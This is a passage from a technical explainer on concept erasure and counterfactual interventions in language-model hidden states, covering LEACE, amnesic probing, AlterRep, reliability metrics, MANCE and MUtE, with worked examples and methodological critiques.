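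Even where the optimum is unique, finding it takes a lot of computation. Every b has to be combined with every a, so 10,000 hidden states give 100 million pairs, and the calculation must be repeated for each candidate subspace. Guerner and colleagues call direct optimisation intractable and leave a workable approximation to future work. They use q only to evaluate a subspace found by an existing erasure method. That method relies on observed data, so correlations between the concept and other features can still lead to the wrong subspace.

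## What the independence baseline found in GPT-2 and Llama 2

Guerner and colleagues applied the recombination baseline to GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 7B, and used a smaller French GPT-2 for grammatical gender. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on newer models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, a related later paper by Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, looks for a better way to remove information in amnesic probing, but it tests whether a model does worse at its task without the information.

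### Finding the direction with LEACE

For verbal number, the training data were Wikipedia sentences, each with its actual verb and the same verb in the other number. For French gender, Guerner and colleagues took nouns with adjectives from three annotated corpora and changed the adjective's gender. They left out all contexts in which the next word has no concept value. These contexts make up the vast majority of ordinary text, and erasing number from them is trivial. This leaves two values per concept, so each concept subspace is a single direction.

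To find the direction, they used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced in *LEACE* (2023). Null-space removal trains one probe after another, whereas LEACE is a formula. For singular and plural, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average hidden state μ, the covariance matrix S (which records how the coordinates vary together), and the difference δ between the average plural state and the average singular state.
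2. Subtract μ from each hidden state and multiply by S^(−1/2). This is called whitening. It gives every direction the same variance and removes the correlations between coordinates.
3. Delete the component along the whitened δ.
4. Multiply by S^(1/2) and add μ again.

If R is the projection onto the whitened δ, the whole edit is

LEACE(h) = h − S^(1/2) R S^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Afterwards, the average singular state and the average plural state are the same, so no linear probe can reach a lower cross-entropy than a probe that ignores the hidden state. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE achieves this with the smallest average squared change of any edit that consists of a matrix multiplication and a constant shift.

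The four hidden states from the previous section illustrate the edit. Each state has a number coordinate, which is +1 for "pl" and −1 for "sg", and a lemma coordinate, which is +1 for "walk" and −1 for "go". The two coordinates have the same sign in 80% of the observed data, so the average "pl" state is (1, 0.6) and the average "sg" state is (−1, −0.6).

| Hidden state | Observed probability | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
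|---|---|---|---|
| walk, pl | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| walk, sg | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.6) |
| go, sg | 0.4 | (−1, −1) | (0, −0.4) |
| go, pl | 0.1 | (1, −1) | (0, −1.6) |

Both averages are now (0, 0), but the four states still differ, so a nonlinear probe could recover the number every time. LEACE has also changed the lemma coordinate, because lemma and number were correlated in the data.

The example also shows that it is ambiguous which direction should define the concept subspace. The amount LEACE subtracts depends only on the number coordinate, but it subtracts along the slanted direction (1, 0.6). Guerner and colleagues define their split with a perpendicular projection, which requires these two directions to be the same. The split is correct if the concept subspace is the number coordinate, but using the slanted direction mixes number with lemma. Their paper doesn't explain how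 they dealt with this.

Once fitted, a LEACE projection needs no labels, so it can split any hidden state the model produces. *LEACE* also derives an "oracle" version, which makes a smaller change by subtracting the part of the hidden state that the text's label predicts, but it can't split a hidden state when that label is unknown.

### Sampling and recombining

To estimate the distributions, Guerner and colleagues let each model write texts from scratch until it produced an end marker or reached its maximum length. They sampled the next word in two ways, from all words and from only the most probable ones. They stored the hidden state at every step, split these states with the LEACE projection, and recombined random samples of the parts. For each concept, they fitted three projections on different random splits of the training data and evaluated each one three times.

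When a word consisted of several tokens, they edited only the hidden state before the first token and let the model compute the rest as usual. This can leave information behind even if the projection is perfect. Suppose "disambiguates" is split into "disambiguate" and "s". The singular and plural forms of the verb then start with the same token, so the number is determined only at the second token, where the hidden state is unedited.

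### Number and gender

The table gives the ratios for the two grammatical concepts. Observed erasure uses the information that the complement holds in observed data, and the other ratios use the counterfactual distribution in the numerator.

| | Number, GPT-2 | Number, Llama 2 | Gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual erasure | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Observed erasure | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
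| Encapsulation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Containment | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The choice of baseline makes little difference for number, the concept that motivated the construction. The gap is 0.09 in GPT-2 and 0.01 in Llama 2, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05. This is plausible because most English verbs occur often in both forms, unlike "walk" and "goes" in the invented corpus. Under either baseline, deleting one direction out of more than a thousand removes most of the information about number and does little damage to other information.

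Even a random direction would usually score close to 1 on containment and stability, so the evidence that LEACE found something comes from erasure and encapsulation.

The observed ratio is hard to interpret because hardly any two texts have exactly the same complement b, so b practically identifies the text. By the strict definition, b then holds as much observed information about number as the whole hidden state does, and observed erasure would be close to 0 for every concept. The published values must therefore come from an approximation, which the paper doesn't describe. If Guerner and colleagues ran the output layer on b alone, one ratio measures the effect of deleting the concept part and the other measures the effect of averaging over it. Those can give different answers even when the two parts are independent, as in the log-odds example in the previous section.

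The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. Guerner and colleagues earlier reported that LEACE erased only about 50% of the information about number in GPT-2 and 30% of that about French gender. The concept part held about half of the information about number in both versions, so almost all of the change was in the complement. The earlier version treated multi-token words as having no concept value. Including such words should make erasure look worse, as in the "disambiguates" example, yet the ratio went up in the later version. Something else in the procedure must have had a larger effect, so it seems wise to read 0.78 as "most of the information" rather than a precise share.

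Guerner and colleagues attribute the weak French result to the model, which has fewer parameters and less training data than GPT-2 large. They mention that smaller English models also did notably worse on number. But the French experiment also changed the language, the concept and the dataset, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness is due to the model.

### Opinions about restaurants

The other concepts were the four aspects in CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that Abraham and colleagues had people edit. GPT-2 and Llama 2 don't label reviews, so Guerner and colleagues added an unfinished sentence such as "The food was" to the end of each review and used the hidden state at that point. They determined the concept value from the probabilities of positive and negative adjectives. They had first used the last hidden state of the review, but switched to these prompts because erasure worked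 poorly.

| Concept and model | Counterfactual erasure | Observed erasure | Encapsulation | Sum of the parts relative to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiance, GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Ambiance, Llama 2 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.07 |
| Food, GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Food, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| Noise, GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Noise, Llama 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 1.15 |
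| Service, GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The two baselines often give different results. For food in GPT-2, the complement seems to keep 73% of the information under the observed measure and 26% under the counterfactual one. Guerner and colleagues infer that LEACE found the concept's direction more accurately than the observed measure indicates, and that much of the information left in the complement comes from correlated features. This is likely, since opinions of food and service tend to go together. However, the caveat about deleting and averaging also applies here.

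For ambiance in GPT-2, the ratio is instead lower under the counterfactual baseline. This is mathematically possible if the two parts tend to cancel in observed data. In the four-state example, if "walk" came with "pl" in 37.5% of cases and "go" in 62.5%, the model's tendency to follow the lemma would exactly offset the correlation, and half the verbs would be plural for either lemma. The lemma would then have no observed information about number, but it would still have 0.029 bits under q. Another possible cause is that deleting the concept part pushed the model towards the same kind of adjective after every review, which would make the complement look uninformative.

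Whatever the cause, 0.84 is not a success, because the ambiance direction holds only 9% as much information as the whole hidden state, and the two parts together hold only 25%. This split would rank best on erasure alone, even though LEACE hardly found the concept.

Averaged over all concepts and models, erasure was 0.64, encapsulation 0.50, containment 0.77 and stability 0.83. The scores varied widely, with erasure ranging from 0.29 to 0.84. For the sentiment concepts in the table, stability was between 0.60 and 0.84, so removing a sentiment concept also removed information about which adjective the model would choose. ChatGPT's word lists may be part of the problem. The positive words for noise include "lively" and "quiet", and the negative words include "deafening" and "silent". A single direction seems unlikely to separate the first pair from the second.

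### Why information remains

Guerner and colleagues offer two explanations for erasure ratios below 1, and say they can't tell from their data which is right. LEACE may have picked the wrong direction because it relies on observed correlations, or the model may encode the concept nonlinearly, so that no single direction would be enough.

As the previous section showed, one direction fully determines the choice between "walk" and "walks", so the second explanation can apply to number only if different verbs have different directions. One could test which explanation holds for number by computing the ideal direction for each verb pair from the model's stored word vectors and measuring how much these directions differ. If they are nearly parallel to each other but not to LEACE's direction, then LEACE's direction is the wrong one.

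The ratios describe only LEACE's direction, because searching for the direction with the best counterfactual scores was intractable. Another direction might score higher, so a ratio of 0.29 for noise in Llama 2 isn't evidence that the concept has no linear subspace. The high ratios for number are more informative because they show that at least one direction scores fairly well.

### Setting the number of a verb

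If the concept part controls the verb's number, replacing it should change which verb form the model makes more probable. Guerner and colleagues tested this with the causal formula from the previous section, which combines a text's complement with concept parts from other texts, such as those that require a plural verb. In that case, they counted the intervention as successful if the model gave the plural verb a higher probability than the singular.

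In the first test, the concept part came from random texts. Accuracy fell in contexts that call for a plural, the less common value. Ideal erasure should have this effect, because a model without information about the subject should prefer the more common singular everywhere. It will then be right whenever the context calls for a singular.

Setting the number reversed this bias. In the earlier version of the paper, Guerner and colleagues made GPT-2 prefer the plural in roughly 90% of contexts, including those that already called for a plural. If those made up a third of the contexts and all counted as successes, the intervention would still have worked in about 85% of the others. In the later version, success rates for GPT-2 and Llama 2 almost matched the models' original accuracy at choosing the correct form.

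This is possible even though the concept part holds only about half of the information, because the test measures only which form is more probable. Suppose the concept part adds +4 or −4 to the log odds of a plural, and the complement adds anything between −2 and +2. Once we set the concept part to plural, the chance of a plural varies from 88% to 99.8%, depending on the complement. The complement still provides information about the verb's number, but it never changes which form is more probable. Guerner and colleagues therefore conclude that controlling a concept doesn't require finding its exact causal direction.

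The intervention failed for French gender. Setting the gender to masculine made the French model less likely to choose the masculine form than it was after erasure, and setting it to feminine made no significant difference. Guerner and colleagues say this confirms that their causal model holds only when the split is adequate. Their interpretation is consistent with the poor ratios for gender, but it makes the causal model hard to refute, because a defender can always blame a failed intervention on the subspace.

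### Predicting the effect of an edited review

The last experiment used CEBaB for its original purpose, predicting how a sentiment classifier's output changes when someone edits one aspect of a review. Erasure imitates such an edit poorly. For example, when an editor changes the food in a review from good to bad, erasure instead removes the information about food from the hidden state. Setting the concept part of the hidden state to "negative" comes closer to the edit.

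Guerner and colleagues added this step to null-space removal and to LEACE, and called the resulting methods Do-INLP and Do-LEACE. The table shows the errors for classifiers that predict one to five stars. The first number in each cell is the cosine distance, which measures error in the direction of the effect, and the second is the norm difference, which measures error in its size.

| Classifier | Null-space removal | Do-INLP | LEACE | Do-LEACE | Best other method |
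|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.60 / 0.72 | 0.54 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.66 | 0.99 / 0.67 | 0.59 / 0.40 |
| RoBERTa | 0.59 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.72 | 0.83 / 0.80 | 0.59 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.59 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, setting the value improved both the direction and the size for both LEACE and null-space removal. This is better than in the paper's summary, where the intervention improves only the direction for LEACE and only the size for null-space removal. The results with two or three sentiment classes are more mixed.

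Nothing helped on GPT-2. A cosine distance of 1 means the predicted effect has no tendency to point the same way as the real one. For Do-LEACE, the L2 distance (0.68) is also almost the same as the norm difference (0.67). Both equal the length of the real effect when the predicted effect is zero, so Do-LEACE apparently hardly changed the classifier's output.

Do-INLP or Do-LEACE beat the best other method in 6 of 27 comparisons (three classifiers, three numbers of classes and three error measures), three times by only 0.01. The control that worked well for verb number therefore carried over only partly to opinions about restaurants.

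## Removing a concept or changing its value inside the hidden state

To test whether a language model uses a concept, researchers remove the concept from a hidden state or change its value, run the remaining layers, and compare the new predictions with the original ones. The comparison needs baselines because a large enough edit changes the model's predictions no matter what information it affects.

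### Amnesic probing and its controls

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes the concept:

1. Record the model's predictions on ordinary texts.
2. Find the concept's directions at one layer by null-space removal, and continue until new probes do no better than guessing.
3. Delete all these directions from the hidden states and run the remaining layers.
4. Measure how much less accurate the predictions have become.

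A drop in accuracy suggests that the model relied on the concept, but two controls have to rule out other explanations. One of them, the random-direction control, deletes the same number of directions, chosen at random. If this lowers accuracy as much, the original drop is not evidence about the concept.

The random-direction control matches the number of directions deleted but not the size of the edit. In a space with 768 dimensions, eight random directions account for about 1% of a hidden state's squared length on average, while eight probe directions may account for much more. When Jiang deleted single directions from small networks that track a changing state, he also deleted random directions with nearly the same variance as the probe's. Deleting these random directions never removed more than 0.4% of a network's accuracy above chance.

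The label-restoring control deletes the concept's directions from the hidden state, supplies the correct labels as extra input, and trains the layers above the edit to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain the drop in accuracy. If it doesn't, the edit probably destroyed something else too, although the retraining may also have failed.

Accuracy that recovers when a removed concept is restored can also mislead. A classifier may detect contradictions without using negation words, as in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, yet null-space removal may still reduce it to guessing. If the negation and contradiction labels agree in 80% of texts, the retrained layers can reach 80% accuracy from the restored negation labels alone, regaining much of the lost accuracy even though the original classifier never used negation. Testing on texts where the two labels are independent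 would reveal this.

### Deleting one direction does not remove a concept

As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction of a single probe. To check whether this removes the concept, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited hidden states. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original.

He explains this with a hidden state that stores a value twice, once in each of two coordinates. If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting it leaves the copy in the second, which a new probe can read perfectly. After the deletion, the model fails if its later layers read the first coordinate and is unaffected if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs the information, because the second coordinate still holds it.

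Jiang then used null-space removal to delete up to 100 directions from the networks' 128-coordinate hidden states. The table gives averages over four runs for a transformer and two rival architectures, Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state through the text. Loss is the share of its above-chance accuracy that the network lost.

| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy | Accuracy with shuffled labels | Loss | Loss with random directions |
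|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6% | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% | 50% | 46% | 0% |
| Permutations, transformer | 96 | 19.4% | 17.7% | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31.4% | 24.2% | 93% | 59% |

Deleting a single direction reduced performance by at most 4.9% on parity and permutations, so this shortcut would have suggested that the networks hardly used these values. On bracket depth, deleting 100 of 128 directions does great damage even when they are chosen at random. The comparison is clearer with 32 directions, where the transformer's performance fell by 83% after deleting the probes' directions and by 4% after deleting random ones.

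The large losses on parity and permutations are less surprising than they look because the edited layer was the last of four in most of these networks. The output layer is usually linear, in which case it works much like a linear probe and should fail when all linear probes fail. The result for bracket depth is more informative because it comes from the transformer's first layer, which leaves three layers to recover the depth. In one of the Mamba runs on parity, a new probe scored 51.4% and the network still lost nothing, so it must have read parity in a way that linear probes could not.

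The number of deleted directions also reflects null-space removal more than it reflects the concept. For a concept with two values, LEACE blocks every linear probe by subtracting along one direction. In the example with two copies, that direction is (1, 1), and subtracting along it removes both copies at once.

### Replacing the value

Even if a concept is removed perfectly, it is unclear what the model should do next. For example, a word is either inside a relative clause or outside it, so grammar gives no basis for predicting the model's behavior when the word is neither. If one value is replaced with the other, we can use grammar to predict what the model should do.

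Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, developed a replacement method called AlterRep. It starts from the directions w that null-space removal finds, which are perpendicular to one another and have length 1 here. Write b for the rest of the hidden state. The two edited states are

h⁺ = b + α Σ |w · h| w

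h⁻ = b − α Σ |w · h| w

where α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose there are two directions, with w · h equal to 0.5 and −0.2, and α is 4. The edited values are then 2 and 0.8 in h⁺, and −2 and −0.8 in h⁻. All the original probes classify h⁺ as inside a relative clause and h⁻ as outside one, whatever the text.

The experiment gave BERT sentences such as "The skater the officers love is happy" and had it fill in the main verb, here "is". This verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT uses the clause boundary as English grammar requires, changing the hidden state to mark the verb as inside the clause should make it agree with "officers" more often.

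To find the directions, Ravfogel and colleagues used 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause, along with similar sentences that had none, so the same word could occur both inside and outside a clause. They used only past-tense verbs, which kept visible number agreement out of the training data. They kept eight directions, set α to 4, and edited only the hidden state at the missing verb, one layer at a time.

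In the original 12-layer BERT, the probability of the wrong verb form was about 8% before the edit. Moving the verb "inside" raised this probability by up to 14 points, with the largest effect at layer 7. Moving the verb "outside" lowered it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, because it was already low. Among sentences where BERT had initially given the wrong form the higher probability, the reduction reached 16 points. But an edit that only made BERT's predictions less certain would also reduce the error in sentences selected for their errors, so this figure should be compared with the effect of random edits on the same sentences.

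Two controls support the main result. Edits along ten sets of random directions had very small effects that did not follow the predicted pattern. The real edits had no significant effect on sentences without a relative clause, or on sentences where both nouns had the same grammatical number. The second control is especially useful because, unlike the first, it applies the same edit as the main experiment, but in cases where the concept should not matter.

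Directions from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly. Probes could detect clause boundaries at every layer, but only edits in the middle layers had the predicted effect. In smaller versions of BERT, random edits did more damage, and in the smallest, which has two layers, the targeted edits had no more effect than random ones.

### How completely and how selectively an edit works

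Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared removal and replacement on one scale. They judge each edit with validation probes, which they train on separate data from the probes that guide the edit. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the concept's values after the edit, and P* the intended ones. The distance δ is the total variation distance, which for two values is the difference between the two probabilities of "plural". Completeness is

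1 − δ(P, P*) for replacement

1 − [k / (k − 1)] · δ(P, P*) for removal

where k is the number of values. For replacement, P* gives the new value a probability of 1. For removal, it gives all values the same probability. If the validation probe says "plural" with 90% probability, completeness is 0.9 for an edit meant to make the state plural. For an edit meant to remove number, it is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

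Intervention selectivity measures how little the edit changes another property, and is unrelated to the selectivity of control tasks. If Q and Q′ are the validation probe's probabilities for that property before and after the edit, it is

1 − δ(Q, Q′) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from Q. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that changes nothing is perfectly selective but achieves little completeness, so its reliability is low.

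Canby and colleagues used BERT and Wikipedia sentences like "The boy with the keys locks the door". The target concept was whether the subject was singular or plural, and the other property was whether the noun just before the verb was singular or plural. They made the two properties independent in the validation probes' training data but kept the natural correlation in the data used to guide the edits. Besides AlterRep and null-space removal, they tested RLACE, which searches for a small subspace whose removal stops linear probes from predicting the concept, and three methods that change the hidden state until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value. The table gives each method's most reliable setting at the last layer.

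| Method | Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Replacement, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Null-space removal | Removal, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

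AlterRep was the most reliable method in the last three layers, and the nonlinear methods were in the first nine. The removal methods were the least reliable in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues attribute this to the idea of removal itself. Changing the number of "boy" corresponds to writing "boys", but every English noun has a number, so the validation probes were never trained on a state like the ones removal produces.

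That is a reason to distrust both removal and its completeness scores. If 70% of subjects are singular and the edited states contain no information about number, the best prediction is "singular" with 70% probability, which gives a completeness of only 0.6. A probe could even be 90% certain about a state that is identical for every text, which would give a completeness of 0.2 even though no information is left. Retraining a probe on the edited states, as Jiang did, measures the remaining information directly.

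AlterRep's best setting was α = 0.1. If α has its original meaning, this shrinks the concept part to a tenth, so the result is almost the same as removal. Yet completeness is 1.00, compared with 0.33 for removal. The validation probe's prediction apparently switches from high confidence in one value to high confidence in the other over a short distance, so removal rarely lands on the point where the probe gives both values equal probability.

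Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable edits tended to change BERT's behaviour more. BERT chose the correct verb form 98.6% of the time before editing, but AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. However, replacement should lower accuracy more than removal even if both work perfectly. Giving every subject the opposite number should make every answer wrong, while after removal the model can still choose the more common form.

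### Concepts that can be absent

Toker and colleagues also restricted erasure in their tests of explanation methods because some concepts have no natural "no value" state. They used LEACE only on the disease dataset, where the concepts are symptoms, such as a headache, that a patient may not have. They consider erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender or occupation, where a change replaces one real value with another.

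LEACE performed poorly even on symptoms, which can meaningfully be absent. It ranked the effects of two concept changes correctly 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from random rankings, while the best matching method reached 75%. One likely reason is that LEACE gives the hidden states of texts with and without a symptom the same average, the average over all texts, rather than moving them to the symptom's absent value. If 30% of patients have headaches, that average lies 30% of the way from "no headache" to "headache".

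### States that no text produces

Replacement, like recombination, can create hidden states that no text produces, so the model's response to them may not reflect how it normally works. Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which an edit appeared to change a feature but actually worked through a normally dormant pathway.

Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate of a hidden state is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, but the later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 in natural states, but the later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher takes (1, 1) as the concept direction and replaces a plural state's component along it with a singular state's. This turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). The model's output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the model uses the grammatical number stored in the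 first coordinate.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to keep edits within the range of natural states. They assume that these states lie near a manifold, a curved region with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that edits along it do less damage to other concepts. Their method removes a concept in small steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction in which its output changes fastest at the current state.
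2. Find the nearest natural hidden states and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies within those directions, giving more weight to the ones with more variation.
4. Reduce the state's component along the result, moving no further than a fixed fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.
5. Repeat, and retrain the probe every eight rounds.

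A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and removes the largest differences in how the two classes' coordinates vary together. Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings, of which 39 paired each of 13 language models with each of three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety) and 80 used attributes of faces in photographs. In each setting, they trained a new nonlinear probe on the edited states and measured how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common value. They also limited how much accuracy a probe could lose on a control concept, such as profession when they erased gender. The table shows the results for language models, with the number of settings that stayed within this limit in brackets.

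| Method | Remaining accuracy above guessing, limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

LEACE was not designed to stop nonlinear probes, so the last row is the more relevant comparison. The constrained version does better there, but the unconstrained version also uses one step size for all states instead of adapting it to each state's neighbourhood, which could explain part of the difference. Avitan and colleagues also chose each method's best step by its scores on the test texts. A probe's accuracy on 2,400 test texts varies by about a point through chance alone, so the figure of 0.0 is probably a little too good.

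More importantly for whether the model uses the concept, these scores come from probes on the edited states, so they don't show how the language model would continue from those states. We would expect edits that stayed natural to do less damage to a control concept, but measuring that damage doesn't directly test whether the edits were natural.

### Counterfactuals from optimal erasure

*MUtE* takes a different approach and derives replacement from removal. An ideal erasure leaves no information about the concept but allows anyone who knows the concept's original value to recover the original state. To achieve this, it uses a separate reversible function for each value, and all the functions produce the same distribution. If f_sg is the function for singular states and f_pl the one for plural states, the plural counterpart of a singular state x is

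f_pl⁻¹(f_sg(x))

Suppose singular states are normally distributed with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and plural states with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation erases the difference between the two distributions. A singular state at −1 becomes 1 after erasure. Multiplying by the plural standard deviation and adding the plural mean gives its plural counterpart, 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Together, the counterparts of the singular states have the same distribution as real plural states, so they are natural by this standard.

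When there are many dimensions, the method rotates the space, reshapes each coordinate to follow a standard normal distribution separately for each concept value, and repeats. The first round aligns the medians, so most of the change is a shift. The method needs a classifier to choose which function to apply to each state, so when the classifier makes a mistake, the state gets the wrong function.

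*MUtE* tested the counterparts by converting them back into text. It represented 628 short biographies as vectors from a text-embedding model, then edited the vectors to change the person's gender. In the resulting text, 85% of gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 46% for adding the average difference between the two groups and 65% for a linear method that also matches their spread. Vectors of correctly rewritten biographies produced text in which 98% matched.

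The more complete edit also changed more of the text. BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct rewriting, was 33 for *MUtE* and about 61 for the two simpler methods. In one example, the edit changed the man to a woman but also changed Mercyhurst College's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. The paper attributes the simpler methods' high overlap to their leaving too much of the original unchanged. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why editing gender also changed the college's location.

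### Does natural mean confounded?

An edit that reproduces the natural distribution also reproduces its correlations. In the earlier example with four hidden states, "walk" accounts for 20% of singular states and 80% of plural ones. For the plural counterparts of singular states to match the distribution of real plural states, at least 60% of the singular states must change from "go" to "walk". A researcher who uses these counterparts to measure the effect of number would find that number strongly affects the choice between "walk" and "go". Recombination, by contrast, would leave the lemma part unchanged.

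Constraining edits to a manifold can have a similar effect, even when the probe reads only the concept. Suppose the number and lemma coordinates vary equally around some hidden state and have a correlation of 0.6. Neighbouring states then vary twice as much along (1, 1) as along (1, −1), measured in standard deviations. If the probe's direction is (1, 0), the weighting in MANCE changes it to (0.95, 0.32), so the edit moves the lemma coordinate a third as far as the number coordinate. The experiments with faces also suggest that correlation makes the task harder. MANCE++ stayed within the two limits for 39 and 40 of 40 attributes when the control attributes were weakly related to the target, but for 19 and 34 when they were strongly related.

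These methods can therefore bring back the confounding that independence was meant to remove. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the features are correlated. If education influences experience, a study of education's total effect should let experience change with it. If the topic of a text influences both its verbs and their number, changing the number should not change the verbs. The distribution of hidden states looks the same in both cases, so a researcher can't use naturalness to decide which features to hold constant.

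But independence doesn't always require unnatural states. In the example with four states, every combination of number and lemma occurs in real text, and recombination changes only how often each one appears. The conflict is unavoidable only when a combination never occurs, like "walks" in the corpus with two verbs. Researchers can look for such cases by comparing each recombined state's distance to the nearest natural state with the usual distance between natural states. They can then repeat the measurement without the outliers to see whether the result holds.
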